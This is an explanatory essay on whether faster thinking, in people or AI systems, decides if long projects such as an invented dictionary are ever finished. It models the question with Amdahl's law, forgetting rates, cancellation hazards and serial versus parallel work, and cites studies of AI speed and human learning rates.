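# Does Thinking Faster Decide Whether Decades-Long Projects Are Ever Finished?

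## What speed of thought means for projects that take years

Speed of cognition is how much thinking or learning one mind does per unit of calendar time, at a fixed quality. The idea appears mostly in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), because a computer might think many times faster than a person. It applies equally to a mathematician whose proof needs twenty years of work, or to a scholar compiling a dictionary.

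One view is that extra speed only brings completion of a long project sooner, so someone who works twice as fast finishes a ten-year dictionary in five. A stronger view is that speed can decide whether the project is ever finished. Editors die, patrons lose interest and the language changes, so a dictionary that advances slowly enough may never reach the letter Z. If the stronger view is right about some projects, speed on those projects is worth more than the years it saves, because the slow worker never finishes.

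### Speed, copies and quality

"Faster" can mean several things when applied to minds. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence, which he defined as intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general domains. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

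The same distinctions apply in an ordinary office. A clerk who completes a tax return in one hour when colleagues need ten has a speed-up (written *s*) of 10. Ten ordinary clerks also average one return an hour between them, but a client with a single return still waits ten hours for it. These clerks are parallel copies, which raise total output without making any single chain of thought faster. An accountant who spots a deduction that none of the clerks would ever notice has a higher quality of cognition, meaning the accountant can work out things the clerks can't.

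*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) repeats Bostrom's illustration of pure speed, a simulated human brain running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times normal speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is right, since five hours at that rate come to 50,000 hours of thought, or more than five years without sleep. But while a thesis on Kant might be ready by evening, one on how oak seedlings survive drought would take far longer, because the seedlings would still grow at their normal rate.

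Whether copies can stand in for speed depends on how the work divides. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet: a person working ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. Other searches divide well. METR, which tests AI systems, notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that many workers can split up a ten-million-word text to find one passage. For the same reason, METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

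The guide concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can do, at least as well. It considers one counterexample, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, and answers that a single fast system could try varied approaches in turn. That seems right for a system that can change its approach, but a sped-up version of one particular person would keep that person's blind spots.

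Speed does not obviously make up for missing quality either. Bostrom mentions people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise a simple tune but otherwise function normally, and nothing suggests that an extra hour with the tune would help them. He also suspected that some problems are too tangled for any number of ordinary people to solve, because they have no steps that anyone could check separately. A quality superintelligence might solve them, and perhaps a speed superintelligence could too.

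Bostrom compared the three forms of superintelligence by their direct reach, which is what a system can do as it stands, and their indirect reach, which also includes what it could do after first building something better than itself. He found no firm ranking by direct reach. Speed is best for long series of steps that have to come in order, numbers are best for work that can be divided, and quality is "in some vague sense" the most capable of all. But he held that all three have the same indirect reach, because each could in time develop the technology to create the others. He put present-day humanity in the same class, assuming people eventually build some form of superintelligence.

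The words "in time" and "eventually" matter a great deal here. Equal indirect reach means that a slow mind can eventually achieve what a fast one can, provided nothing essential runs out first. The stronger view of speed is compatible with everything Bostrom wrote about reach, but it holds that for some projects something essential does run out, so the slow mind never finishes them.

### Thinking time and waiting time

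Suppose a couple wants to build a house. They spend six months learning what they need to know, drawing plans and working out the budget. The council then takes three months to approve the plans, and the builders take nine. The six months are thinking time (*C*), which shrinks as cognition speeds up. The other twelve are waiting time (*E*), which faster thought does not shorten directly. If the stages follow one another, the total is

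T = C/s + E

With *s* = 1 the house takes 18 months. If the couple think twice as fast, it takes 15 months, and if they think ten times as fast, it takes 12.6. No speed-up gets it below 12, because speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. The builders have become the bottleneck, the slowest necessary part, which limits the whole job once the rest is fast. If the couple had instead spent 18 months translating a long novel, which is nearly all thinking, a tenfold speed-up would have cut that to under two months.

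The formula is a little too strict in treating *E* as fixed, because faster thinking can reduce waiting indirectly. A couple who could do ten times as much thinking before sending in their drawings could check them against every regulation, and so avoid a refusal and another three months' wait.

It also matters whose thinking gets faster. METR reports that evaluating an AI model takes at least one to two weeks, even though the around 1,000 runs involved should in theory need only about a day. Software breaks, tasks need repair, and human reviewers check the runs that look like cheating. A model that worked infinitely fast would save METR roughly one day. The review would take less time if the reviewers thought faster, but a faster model would still have to wait for it.

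In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter looked at the same situation from the point of view of the mind inside it. If an agent (anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them) and its environment speed up equally, only the pace of their interaction changes, and without an outside clock there is no net effect. If only the agent speeds up, the result is the same as if the environment had slowed down. Bostrom's fast mind sees a dropped teacup drift towards the carpet for several hours, although a one-metre fall would seem to take closer to an hour and a quarter.

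Speeding up the environment and speeding up the agent affect decisions differently. An agent in a faster environment receives more information per action, so its decisions are better informed as long as it can process that information. Hutter gives the example of slow colleagues. If they replied faster, your output would improve, and it would feel to you the same as being slowed down yourself. An agent that speeds up gets less new information per hour of its own experience but can reflect more on each observation. Its decisions should be better reasoned, though Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can extract from limited information. The house-building couple at ten times normal speed can think ten times as long about each letter from the council, but they don't get any more letters.

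For a project lasting decades, this equivalence has two effects. The oak seedlings and the builders are part of the environment, and they become more tedious to a faster mind, which takes some of the value out of the modest view. But the environment also includes sources of calendar-time loss, which builds up as years pass, such as the colleague who retires in eight years and the grant that ends in three. The stronger view rests on the fact that these also slow down relative to the faster mind's work.

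Hutter distinguished speed from intelligence, noting that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, but he did not think the boundary was sharp. Many algorithms give better answers with more computation, so a faster machine can return the same answer sooner or, until the algorithm levels off, a better answer by the same deadline. The definition of speed of cognition therefore simplifies matters by holding quality fixed, which is useful because otherwise any improvement could count as speed.

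### How fast an AI system thinks

The speed of individual components is the easiest figure to find and the least informative. Bostrom (2009) wrote in a short essay, *Superintelligence*, that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. His 2014 book of the same title compares a neuron's peak rate of about 200 signals a second with a microprocessor's two billion clock cycles a second, a factor of ten million. A mind built from fast components need not be faster by the same factor.

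The online essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why this is true of the chips that run language models. The clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but useful work takes much longer. One matrix multiplication, the basic operation of these models, takes at least 4.5 microseconds on an Nvidia A100 chip, and about 100 microseconds when it uses the hardware efficiently. A typical model performs about 200 of them in sequence, each needing the result of the one before. Each token (a word or part of a word) therefore takes 20 milliseconds, so the model produces 50 tokens a second, not far from human reading speed. The chip can serve many users in the same 20 milliseconds by running copies in parallel, but this doesn't make any one copy faster. A commenter under the essay objects that purpose-built hardware could run a model around a million times faster than a brain. That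 may be possible, but the clock rate of existing chips isn't evidence for it.

Tokens per second is a better measure, and the numbers are lower than many people would guess. The essay dates from the time of GPT-4, and leading models in 2026 write at much the same rate. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives 62.2 tokens a second on its page for *Claude Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic released in September 2026, and lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 45 on its maximum effort setting. Models have become far more capable over the same period. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, found the same pattern in GPT-4 and GPT-5. They scored each model on ten equally weighted abilities, including the speed of simple operations such as reading, copying and reacting. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both got 3 points out of 10 for speed.

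Anthropic already sells something close to a pure speed-up. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second and has a fast mode that runs at about 2.5 times the standard rate.

Tokens per second isn't enough to predict when the work will be ready, because models differ in how much they write before they answer. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra takes 19.2 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis's main set of tests. One setting lower, it takes 9.4 minutes at a nearly identical 47 tokens a second. That is roughly 52,000 tokens per task at maximum effort and 27,000 at the lower setting, and the extra writing raises its score from 55 to 57. (These figures vary, and another reading from the firm has 22.2 minutes and 39 tokens a second for the maximum setting.) The fastest models in Artificial Analysis's *Comparison of Models* are GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra at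 low effort, at 0.6 and 1.2 minutes per task, but neither is among the highest scorers.

METR times people on the same tasks it gives AI agents, mostly in software, and reports that the agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete successfully. It gives no exact factor because an agent's time varies so much with the company running the model and the software around it. The human times are also probably longer than an insider's would be, since METR's contractors are capable but new to each task and lack the background of someone in the job. The agents' advantage over an insider is therefore likely smaller.

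METR attributes the agents' time savings largely to taking fewer actions, and only partly to faster coding. The agents often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that processing speed is partly a matter of hardware and networks and partly cognitive, because it depends on the strategy a system chooses and how well it connects a problem with what it knows. Measured task times therefore mix speed with quality. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on a set of computer-use tasks at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The ratio of the times is 1.9, but the newer model also succeeds more often, so 1.9 is not a speed-up at fixed quality.

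A speed-up factor divides one worker's finishing time by another's, so it is undefined when only one of them can finish the task. This is common in practice. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The agent has no speed-up factor on the tasks it always failed. A system's capability level describes what it can finish at all. METR expresses this as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. METR (2026) warns against reading that figure as the length of time an AI can work on its own.

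## How working too slowly can mean never finishing

Slowness can end a project in four ways. The worker can run out of time, forget things as fast as they learn them, have the project cancelled, or decide at the start that it would take too many years to be worth doing. Each has a simple formula. An invented editor who plans to compile the first full dictionary of a small language can illustrate all four.

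### Running out of time

Suppose the dictionary needs 30 years of thinking time and 10 years of waiting time, mostly for speakers in distant villages to answer letters. The editor retires in 20 years and has no successor. (These numbers are invented.) If *H* is the number of years available, the editor finishes only if

C/s + E ≤ H

The editor has 20 years to finish the dictionary, but the work takes 40 years at normal speed. An editor who thinks 2.5 times as fast needs 22 years and still retires before finishing. At 3 times normal speed, the work takes 20 years and the editor finishes just in time. Above that speed, the modest view is correct that thinking faster only brings the completion date forward.

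Solving for speed gives *s* ≥ *C*/(*H* − *E*), which is valid only if *H* is larger than *E*. If the letters took 25 years instead of 10, no speed-up would be enough, because the editor would retire while still waiting for replies.

The deadline matters less when an unfinished project is still useful. A dictionary that stops at the letter T still helps most readers, but a proof without its last step may be worth very little. The deadline can also move if the publisher finds a second editor, although the new editor would have to learn the language first, which adds to *C*.

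Amdahl's law comes from the same sum. The project originally takes C + E years, and after the speed-up it takes C/s + E, so the project as a whole goes faster by a factor of

(C + E) / (C/s + E)

Let *p* be the share of the original time that went on thinking, C/(C + E). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by C + E turns it into

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

This is the usual form of the law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the expression approaches 1/(1 − *p*). For the dictionary, *p* is 0.75, so the project can never go more than four times as fast. A tenfold speed-up in thinking makes it about 3.1 times as fast. The editor needs a factor of 2 to finish before retirement, which is possible. With 25 years of letters, the editor would need a factor of 2.75 but the limit would be 2.2, so no speed-up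 in thinking would be enough.

Another computer scientist, John Gustafson, pointed out in 1988 that people with more computing power usually take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. An editor who thought ten times faster but still worked until retirement would have ten years left for thinking after the letters, and could put a hundred years' worth of thought into the dictionary.

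### Forgetting as fast as learning

The editor also has to learn the language. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the editor learns 1,000 words a year, forgets 5% of their vocabulary each year, and needs to know 25,000 words to do the job. At 20,000 words, the editor would forget 1,000 words a year, as many as they learn, so their vocabulary would stop growing and never reach 25,000.

In general, let *K* be what someone knows, *L* what they learn in a year at normal speed, and δ the fraction they lose each year. Knowledge then grows at the rate

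dK/dt = sL − δK

Growth stops when the two terms on the right are equal, which happens at K = sL/δ. Someone who starts with no knowledge has K(t) = (sL/δ)(1 − exp(−δt)) after *t* years, where exp(x) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. For the invented editor, this gives the following results.

| Speed-up | Most words the editor can ever know | Years to reach 25,000 | Years if the editor forgot nothing |
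|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | never | 25 |
| 1.3 | 26,000 | 65 | 19 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 200,000 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The editor reaches the goal only if the speed-up is more than 1.25, and just above that it still takes a lifetime. Raising the speed-up fivefold, from 2 to 10, gets the editor there about seven times sooner, because there is less time to forget.

The 5% is invented, but it is close to one measured rate. *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis, 2022) used the way Greece assigns its teachers to estimate how much skill they lose while out of work. It found that an extra year without formal employment lowered their students' later test scores by 0.05 standard deviations, and it estimated the rate of skill loss at 4.3% a year. At that rate the editor would get stuck at about 23,300 words. But someone who uses a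 language every day probably forgets it more slowly than an unemployed teacher loses teaching skills. At 3% a year the normal-speed editor would reach 25,000 words in 46 years, and would then run into the retirement problem instead. The outcome depends just as much on how fast people really learn.

Organisations may forget less than individuals do. An influential study had found that Lockheed lost much of its aircraft-building know-how when production slowed. In *Is forgetting a problem?* (2011), Douglas Clement describes a reply by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked on the costs of the MD-80 airliner at its manufacturer. The three economists studied what happened to costs around strikes, when supervisors kept the line going without the usual workers. Costs rose slightly and then quickly returned to normal. When they added strikes and parts shortages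 to their model of production, forgetting played a much smaller role. This is good evidence that a company can keep its know-how through a strike, but weaker evidence about a project that lasts for decades, in which the supervisors retire too.

People have to relearn a subject when their knowledge goes out of date, just as they do when they forget it. Medical researchers face this when they write systematic reviews, which collect and weigh all the studies on a question. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate that half of all reviews in fields with many publications are out of date in just under three years. It also cites a finding that half of the reviews from Cochrane, a major publisher of systematic reviews, came out more than two years after their original plan. When one team updated a review of animal studies of nerve pain after three years, it had 11,000 new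 publications to screen.

If reviews go out of date at a constant rate, a median of three years means a loss of about 23% a year. An editor who forgot words that fast would never know more than about 4,300. This comparison probably overstates the problem, since a review can be out of date when most of its studies are still sound. But a review team that needs four years in such a field may well have to start again before it publishes.

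### Losing the project

Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that the publisher cancels the dictionary. This number is invented too. If the yearly risk of abandonment is λ and stays the same, the chance that a project survives for the *T* years it needs is

exp(−λT)

A dictionary that needs 40 years has a 30% chance of being finished, compared with 74% for one that needs 10 years and 89% for one that needs 4. No threshold speed decides the outcome, so a slow editor might still finish and a fast one might not. Thinking faster also can't remove the risk that the publisher cancels while the editor is waiting for letters. If the letters take ten years, even an editor who thought infinitely fast would have only a 74% chance of finishing.

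Statisticians call λ a hazard. *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (2022) applies the idea to software written largely by volunteers. The hazard here is the chance that developers abandon a project at a certain point, given that it has survived until then. About 62% of the projects had not clearly been abandoned by the end of the study period. The analysis includes those projects for as long as they were observed, without counting them as abandoned. Leaving them out would make abandonment look more common than it is.

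Real hazards rarely stay constant. *Converging Work-Talk Patterns in Online Task-Oriented Communities* (2014), which models when developers leave online communities, gives the general formula S(t) = exp(−∫h), where *S* is the chance of surviving to time *t* and the integral adds up the hazard *h* until then. Suppose the publisher's yearly risk is 6% for the first five years and 1% afterwards, because publishers don't like to cancel work they have already paid for. The 40-year dictionary now has a 52% chance, the 10-year one 70% and the 4-year one 79%. Speed still helps, but much less than before, since even a fast editor spends most of the project in the risky early years.

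Rising costs are one reason projects lose their backers, and transport projects that take longer tend to run further over budget. *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (2013) found that, among 101 projects that took less than 13 years from the decision to build until opening, each additional year went with another 4.64 percentage points of cost overrun. By the study's formula, a five-year project would run about 24% over budget and a ten-year project about 47%. *Different Cost Performance* (2013) found a similar 3.74% per year in 78 Dutch projects.

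In *How Big Things Get Done with Bent Flyvbjerg*, Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, told the BCG Henderson Institute that "the longer a project is, the more risk it is exposed to". He still advises thinking slowly at the beginning and then building fast. A manager who thought faster could do the same careful planning in fewer months, but pouring the concrete would take just as long.

### Deciding not to start

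A project can also fail before it begins. Let *V* be the number of years the editor would be willing to give up for a finished dictionary. If the editor can do other things while waiting for letters, the dictionary is worth starting only if

V > C/s

Suppose *V* is 6 years and the dictionary needs 30 years of thought. The editor will then start it only if the speed-up is more than 5.

In *Speed matters* (2021), a post on the blog Scattered Thoughts, the programmer Jamie Brandon describes spending about 100 hours making a text editor for writing code. Brandon thought it was worth a few weeks' work, since it was a chance to learn some graphics programming and Brandon now uses the editor every day. At a tenth of the speed, it would have taken most of a year, which Brandon calls a waste. If Brandon had worked ten times faster, it would have taken 10 hours, and a couple of such projects would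 have fit into every month alongside a full-time job.

Tenfold differences like this may not be unusual. Brandon wrote two libraries that do nearly the same thing, one in 2012 and one in 2018. The first took work on 61 days spread over more than a year, and the second took work on 9 days over two months. Brandon estimates that the second went at least 5 times faster, and more likely 20 to 30 times. But much of the gain came from setting more concrete goals and making ordinary design decisions faster, so it isn't a clean example of speed at a fixed quality. Nobody used the first library, but Brandon thinks a company still uses the second.

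The formula for *V* leaves out the fact that a faster worker's years are worth more. Suppose the editor, at normal speed, could write one grammar book a year instead of working on the dictionary. Finishing the dictionary would then mean giving up 30 grammars. At ten times the speed, the dictionary takes only 3 years, but the editor could also have written 30 grammars in that time. If the editor would rather have the grammars, extra speed won't change that.

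Speed changes the decision if the editor runs out of good alternatives or cares about the years themselves, and both seem common. There may be only twelve languages nearby that need a grammar, and a fast editor would finish those and then turn to the dictionary. People also have rent to pay and children to see, so it matters how many years the work takes. The years seem to matter for Brandon's text editor too, since a year is a lot of anyone's life to spend on a tool.

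### When extra speed changes nothing

The losses described so far build up as years pass. Losses can also build up with the amount of work done, and then working faster doesn't help in the same way.

Suppose the editor forgets words because new ones push out old ones, so that every 1,000 new words cost 5% of the existing vocabulary. An editor who learns twice as fast now also forgets twice as fast. The equation for knowledge becomes

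dK/dt = sL − sδK = s(L − δK)

Growth stops when K = L/δ, which does not depend on *s*, so there is no longer a threshold and the modest view is correct. With the same invented numbers, the limit is 20,000 words for every editor, so none of them will ever know 25,000. If the dictionary needed only 15,000 words, an editor at normal speed would learn them in about 28 years, and one at ten times the speed in 2.8.

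The same thing happens to the risk of failure. Suppose that in each year's worth of thinking there is a chance μ that the editor makes a fatal mistake, such as misunderstanding the verbs so badly that every later entry is wrong. A faster editor gets through *s* years' worth of thinking per calendar year, so the yearly risk is sμ. But the thinking lasts only C/s years. The chance of getting through it is

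exp(−sμ × C/s) = exp(−μC)

If μ, the failure rate per year of thinking, is 3%, a project that takes 40 years of thinking has a 30% chance of being finished, whatever the speed of thought. This matters for AI agents because they can fail at any of many steps, however quickly they take them.

Most projects probably have both kinds of loss. If the dictionary faces a 2% risk per calendar year and another 1% per year's worth of thinking, the 40-year version has a 30% chance of being finished. A tenfold speed-up raises this to 62%, and no speed-up can raise it above 67%.

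A deadline can also depend on the amount of work done. If a grant pays for 20 years' worth of thinking, however long that takes, a fast editor uses up the money sooner and stops at the same entry as a slow one.

A fast worker can reduce per-step losses by spending some of the saved time on checking. Suppose the editor with a tenfold speed-up does all the work twice, and this catches nine out of ten fatal mistakes. The 40 years of thinking become 80, which take 8 calendar years, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 30% to 89%. An editor at normal speed could do the same checking, but the whole project would take 80 years. Checking works only for mistakes that a second look can find, and an editor who has the wrong theory of the verbs may well apply it again.

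It is often hard to tell from real data which kind of loss occurred. Many of the transport projects that took longer were presumably also larger, with more tunnels and contracts, so their extra costs might come from the additional work rather than the additional years. Delays are a better test because they can add years without adding much work. In the Dutch study, each year of delay was associated with 3.55% more overrun, close to the figure for length, but the result was not statistically significant and delays explained only about 2% of the variation. This is weak support for the idea that time itself raises costs.

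### When many minds can replace one fast mind

If the editor is too slow, the publisher could hire more editors. Whether this works depends on how much of the thinking has to happen in order. Suppose *Q* years of the thinking form a single chain, in which each step needs the result of the one before, and *n* editors can share the rest equally. The project then takes

(C − Q)/n + Q + E

Amdahl's law applies here again, but the thinking that has to happen in order now adds to the part that more editors can't shorten. The dictionary needs 30 years of thinking and 10 years of letters, and it has 20 years left. If 6 years of the thinking have to happen in order, six editors can finish on time. If 12 years do, no number of editors can, because those years and the letters already take 22. One editor who thinks three times as fast would finish on time in both cases.

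More editors can also help with forgetting. Two people who each learn half of the 25,000 words will finish in 20 years, the same as one person working at twice the speed. But if the work requires noticing that two obscure words have the same root, someone has to know both. A team can also keep going after any one member retires, though not if it loses its publisher.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to show the difference between work that can be shared and work that must be done in sequence. In an easy puzzle, many of the blanks can be filled in independently, so several people could work on it at once. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so extra people mostly have to wait. A stack of easy puzzles might take as much work as one hard puzzle, but only the stack gets done faster with more people.

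They also give a formal definition from the theory of computation. It uses a machine made of simple parts arranged in layers. All the parts in a layer work at the same time, and each layer starts only after the one before it finishes. A problem is parallel if such a machine, with a manageable number of parts, can solve it in very few layers, even when the problem is large. "Very few" means a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. If the number of layers were the square of the logarithm to base 2, a problem of size 1,000 would need about 100 layers and one of size a million only about 400. All other problems are inherently serial. Adding parts sometimes reduces the number of layers they need, but the number of parts can grow exponentially and soon become impractically large.

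Liu and colleagues rely on an assumption widely held in their field, that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial. Their candidates include predicting the motion of many colliding particles and answering mathematical questions. They also note that a problem can be inherently serial in general while most of the cases people care about are easy to divide, and that an approximate answer may be good enough and much easier to get in parallel. So their argument doesn't prove that any particular research project has to be done in order.

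Cryptographers have built a problem that almost certainly has to be solved one step at a time. In 1999 the computer scientist Ron Rivest made a puzzle to lock a time capsule at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for 35 years. As Rivest (2019) explains in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, the solver starts with the number 2, squares it, divides by a very large number *n*, and keeps the remainder, then does the same to the remainder, for a total of about 80 trillion squarings. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a thousand computers would be no faster than one.

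According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, the Belgian programmer Bernard Fabrot solved the puzzle in 2019, 15 years early, after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary PC. A second team started roughly three years after Fabrot and finished 25 days after him, because it used a better method of squaring on special hardware and needed only two months.

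However, Rivest made *n* by multiplying two prime numbers, and anyone who knows those primes, as he did, can get the answer quickly without the 80 trillion squarings. The number of steps in a chain therefore depends on what the person doing them knows, and better understanding can sometimes replace both faster work and more workers.

Language models show a similar contrast between long chains and parallel attempts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports tests in which Google's Gemma3 models carried out a long series of steps. In one version, a model reasoned in writing before each answer. In another, it answered many times without reasoning, using about as much text in total, and the majority answer was used. This voting helped a little, but far less than reasoning did. Other researchers have found that voting works very well on mathematics and common-sense questions, though.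 Voting is also a crude way to use many copies of a model, since the copies don't divide the work or share information.

In research projects, the amount of work that can be divided often changes over time. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, call this a problem's surface area. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in a few years and, at its peak, cost about 0.4% of US national income. Levin and Maas argue that the government could have spent 40% in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody yet knew that the work would consist of tasks such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, so there was nothing for thousands of engineers to do. Once physicists had worked that out, more money and people could speed up the project enormously. The dictionary might be similar, with one editor spending years on the spelling and grammar before a hundred assistants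 can start on the entries.

Even work that can be divided doesn't divide perfectly. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two factories doing the same thing can make twice as many robots as one, but two research teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. Researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, and to learn from each other's results and combine them. Trammell argues that there is a limit to how many people can usefully do this at any given time. Better tools can raise the limit. With a good simulator, for example, a robot factory could test many changes at once instead of one after another on the real production line.

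Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, roughly estimate the losses. They assume that when an AI company grows from 800 researchers to 4,000, its effective labour rises with the number of researchers to the power of 0.7, so five times as many people do about 3.1 times as much. From 4,000 to 200,000 they assume a power of 0.3, so fifty times as many people do only about 3.2 times as much. They chose these powers to be cautious about the value of extra workers. They don't apply a similar penalty to speed. If anything, they suspect that 50 years of work is worth more than 50 times one year, because people lose less time getting started and switching between tasks. Brandon similarly says that ten slower Brandons programming together would lose much of their time to coordinating with each other.

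AI systems may lose less time this way than people do. Trammell notes that new copies can start with everything the existing ones know, while a new employee may need years of training. But copies tend to share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

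## Learning a field within one working life

The invented editor had to learn a language before writing a useful entry. Researchers, engineers and doctors similarly spend years learning what others already know before they can add to it, and some may run out of time before they retire.

### Time spent and time needed

In 1963 the psychologist John Carroll proposed that learning at school depends on time. Huitt (2006), in *Overview of Classroom Processes*, gives the model as

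degree of learning = f(time spent / time needed)

Time spent depends on opportunity, the time the school allows, and on perseverance, the time the student is willing to put in. Carroll defined aptitude as the time a person needs, so a student with low aptitude can still learn a subject but takes longer to do so.

Suppose one child needs 20 hours to learn fractions, another needs 40, and the class spends 30 hours on them. The faster child finishes with ten hours to spare, but the slower child still needs ten more when the class moves on to algebra, which is hard to follow without fractions.

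A ratio of time spent to time needed below 1 means that the student has run out of time or given up, much as someone might retire before finishing a project. Carroll's definition of aptitude as the time needed to learn can't hold for everything, since people with amusia don't learn to recognise tunes by listening for longer, but it seems to work for ordinary school subjects. Carroll (1973), in *Fitting A Model of School Learning to Aptitude and Achievement Data*, extended the model to test scores from grades 1 to 12 and found a good fit. Part of a memory test's ability to predict arithmetic scores was connected with how fast children learned, as was part of a vocabulary test's ability to predict reading scores.

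### How much people differ

In *Individual Differences in Associative Learning and Forgetting*, Kyllonen and Tirre (1989) cite research in which the fastest people learned about six times as quickly as the slowest. They wanted to know whether fast learners also forget less.

In one study, 710 young adults learned 13 pairs of names and numbers, such as Jones with 13 and Barnes with 48. A pair left the list once the person had got it right a set number of times in a row, so everyone had to reach the same standard. They then learned the same names with the numbers swapped, which interferes with memory of the originals, and finally tried to recall and relearn the first set. The fast learners remembered more, even though they had studied the pairs the fewest times. But learning speed explained only about 14% of the variation in retention.

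Earlier studies had found that fast and slow learners forget at the same rate. In Benton Underwood's 1954 study, slow learners needed 19 correct answers on an item to have about a 90% chance of getting it right on the next try, while fast learners needed only 9. Once the two groups had the same chance, they also recalled the same amount a day later. Kyllonen and Tirre object that up to a minute and a half passed before the next try, and much forgetting may happen in that time. Someone who forgets quickly would need extra practice to pass such a test, so matching people in this way could hide a difference in how fast they forget. Their own method may have the opposite fault, because three correct answers in a row could reflect a stronger memory in a fast learner than in a slow one.

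For the editor's problem, it doesn't matter much which side is right. There is a minimum speed for learning the language only if faster learners don't forget proportionally faster, and neither side found that they do. Still, a one-day delay is short, and learning 13 name-number pairs is not much like learning a language.

A well-known study from 2023 seems to contradict the 6 to 1 figure. Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues reported an "astonishing regularity" in how fast students learn. As Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, describe it, the study used 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 learners using tutoring software, online courses and educational games. It fitted each student's results on each skill with a straight line:

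log(p / (1 − p)) = starting level + learning rate × T

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer and *T* is the number of earlier attempts at that skill. A typical student started at about 65% and needed about 7 attempts to reach 80%. Students differed a lot in initial knowledge. With an average learning rate, a student at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needed about 13 attempts, and one at the 75th needed about 4. Students differed much less in learning rate, with those at the 25th percentile needing 8 attempts and those at the 75th needing 7.

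Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* (Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali) used data from over 15,000 students, and *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, 2026) used data from 7,161. Both teams work for companies whose software the students used. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports a similar result for general chemistry, where less prepared students started lower but improved about as fast as the others.

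Lee and colleagues fitted the same model to nearly all of the original data, but kept only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. The spread in starting levels hardly changed, while the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%. One likely reason is that people improve quickly at first and then level off, so a line through 5 attempts is steeper than a line through 100. Some tutoring software also stops giving practice once a student has mastered a skill, so quick learners have shorter records than slow ones.

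Using all the data, the medians in the new analysis imply that a student one standard deviation above the average learning rate improves roughly 1.8 times as much per attempt as a student one standard deviation below it. With only the first ten attempts, the ratio is roughly 2.5. Neither ratio is close to 6, but calling the learning rates "astonishingly similar" seems too strong in either case.

The larger and smaller figures also measure different things. Kyllonen and Tirre's participants started with no knowledge of the material, because the pairings, such as Jones with 13, were arbitrary. Koedinger's measure starts with the practice questions, which usually follow some kind of lesson. Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, points out that a student who learns a lot from the lesson and needs little practice can have the same measured learning rate as one who learns little from it and needs a lot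 of practice. The model counts the first student's advantage as initial knowledge. Some of the gap between 4 attempts and 13 may therefore come from faster learning.

Koedinger's measure also counts an attempt the same whether it takes twenty seconds or three minutes, so a student who works twice as fast as a classmate can have the same learning rate and master the skill in half the time. Similar learning rates are therefore compatible with large differences in speed of cognition. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* reports four experiments in which people showed no stable differences in how fast they picked up patterns of movement without trying to, but did differ in processing speed.

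Studies that measure progress against time find larger differences between learners. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, the fastest of 36 adults moved through online Python lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. The faster learners also tended to write more accurate programs.

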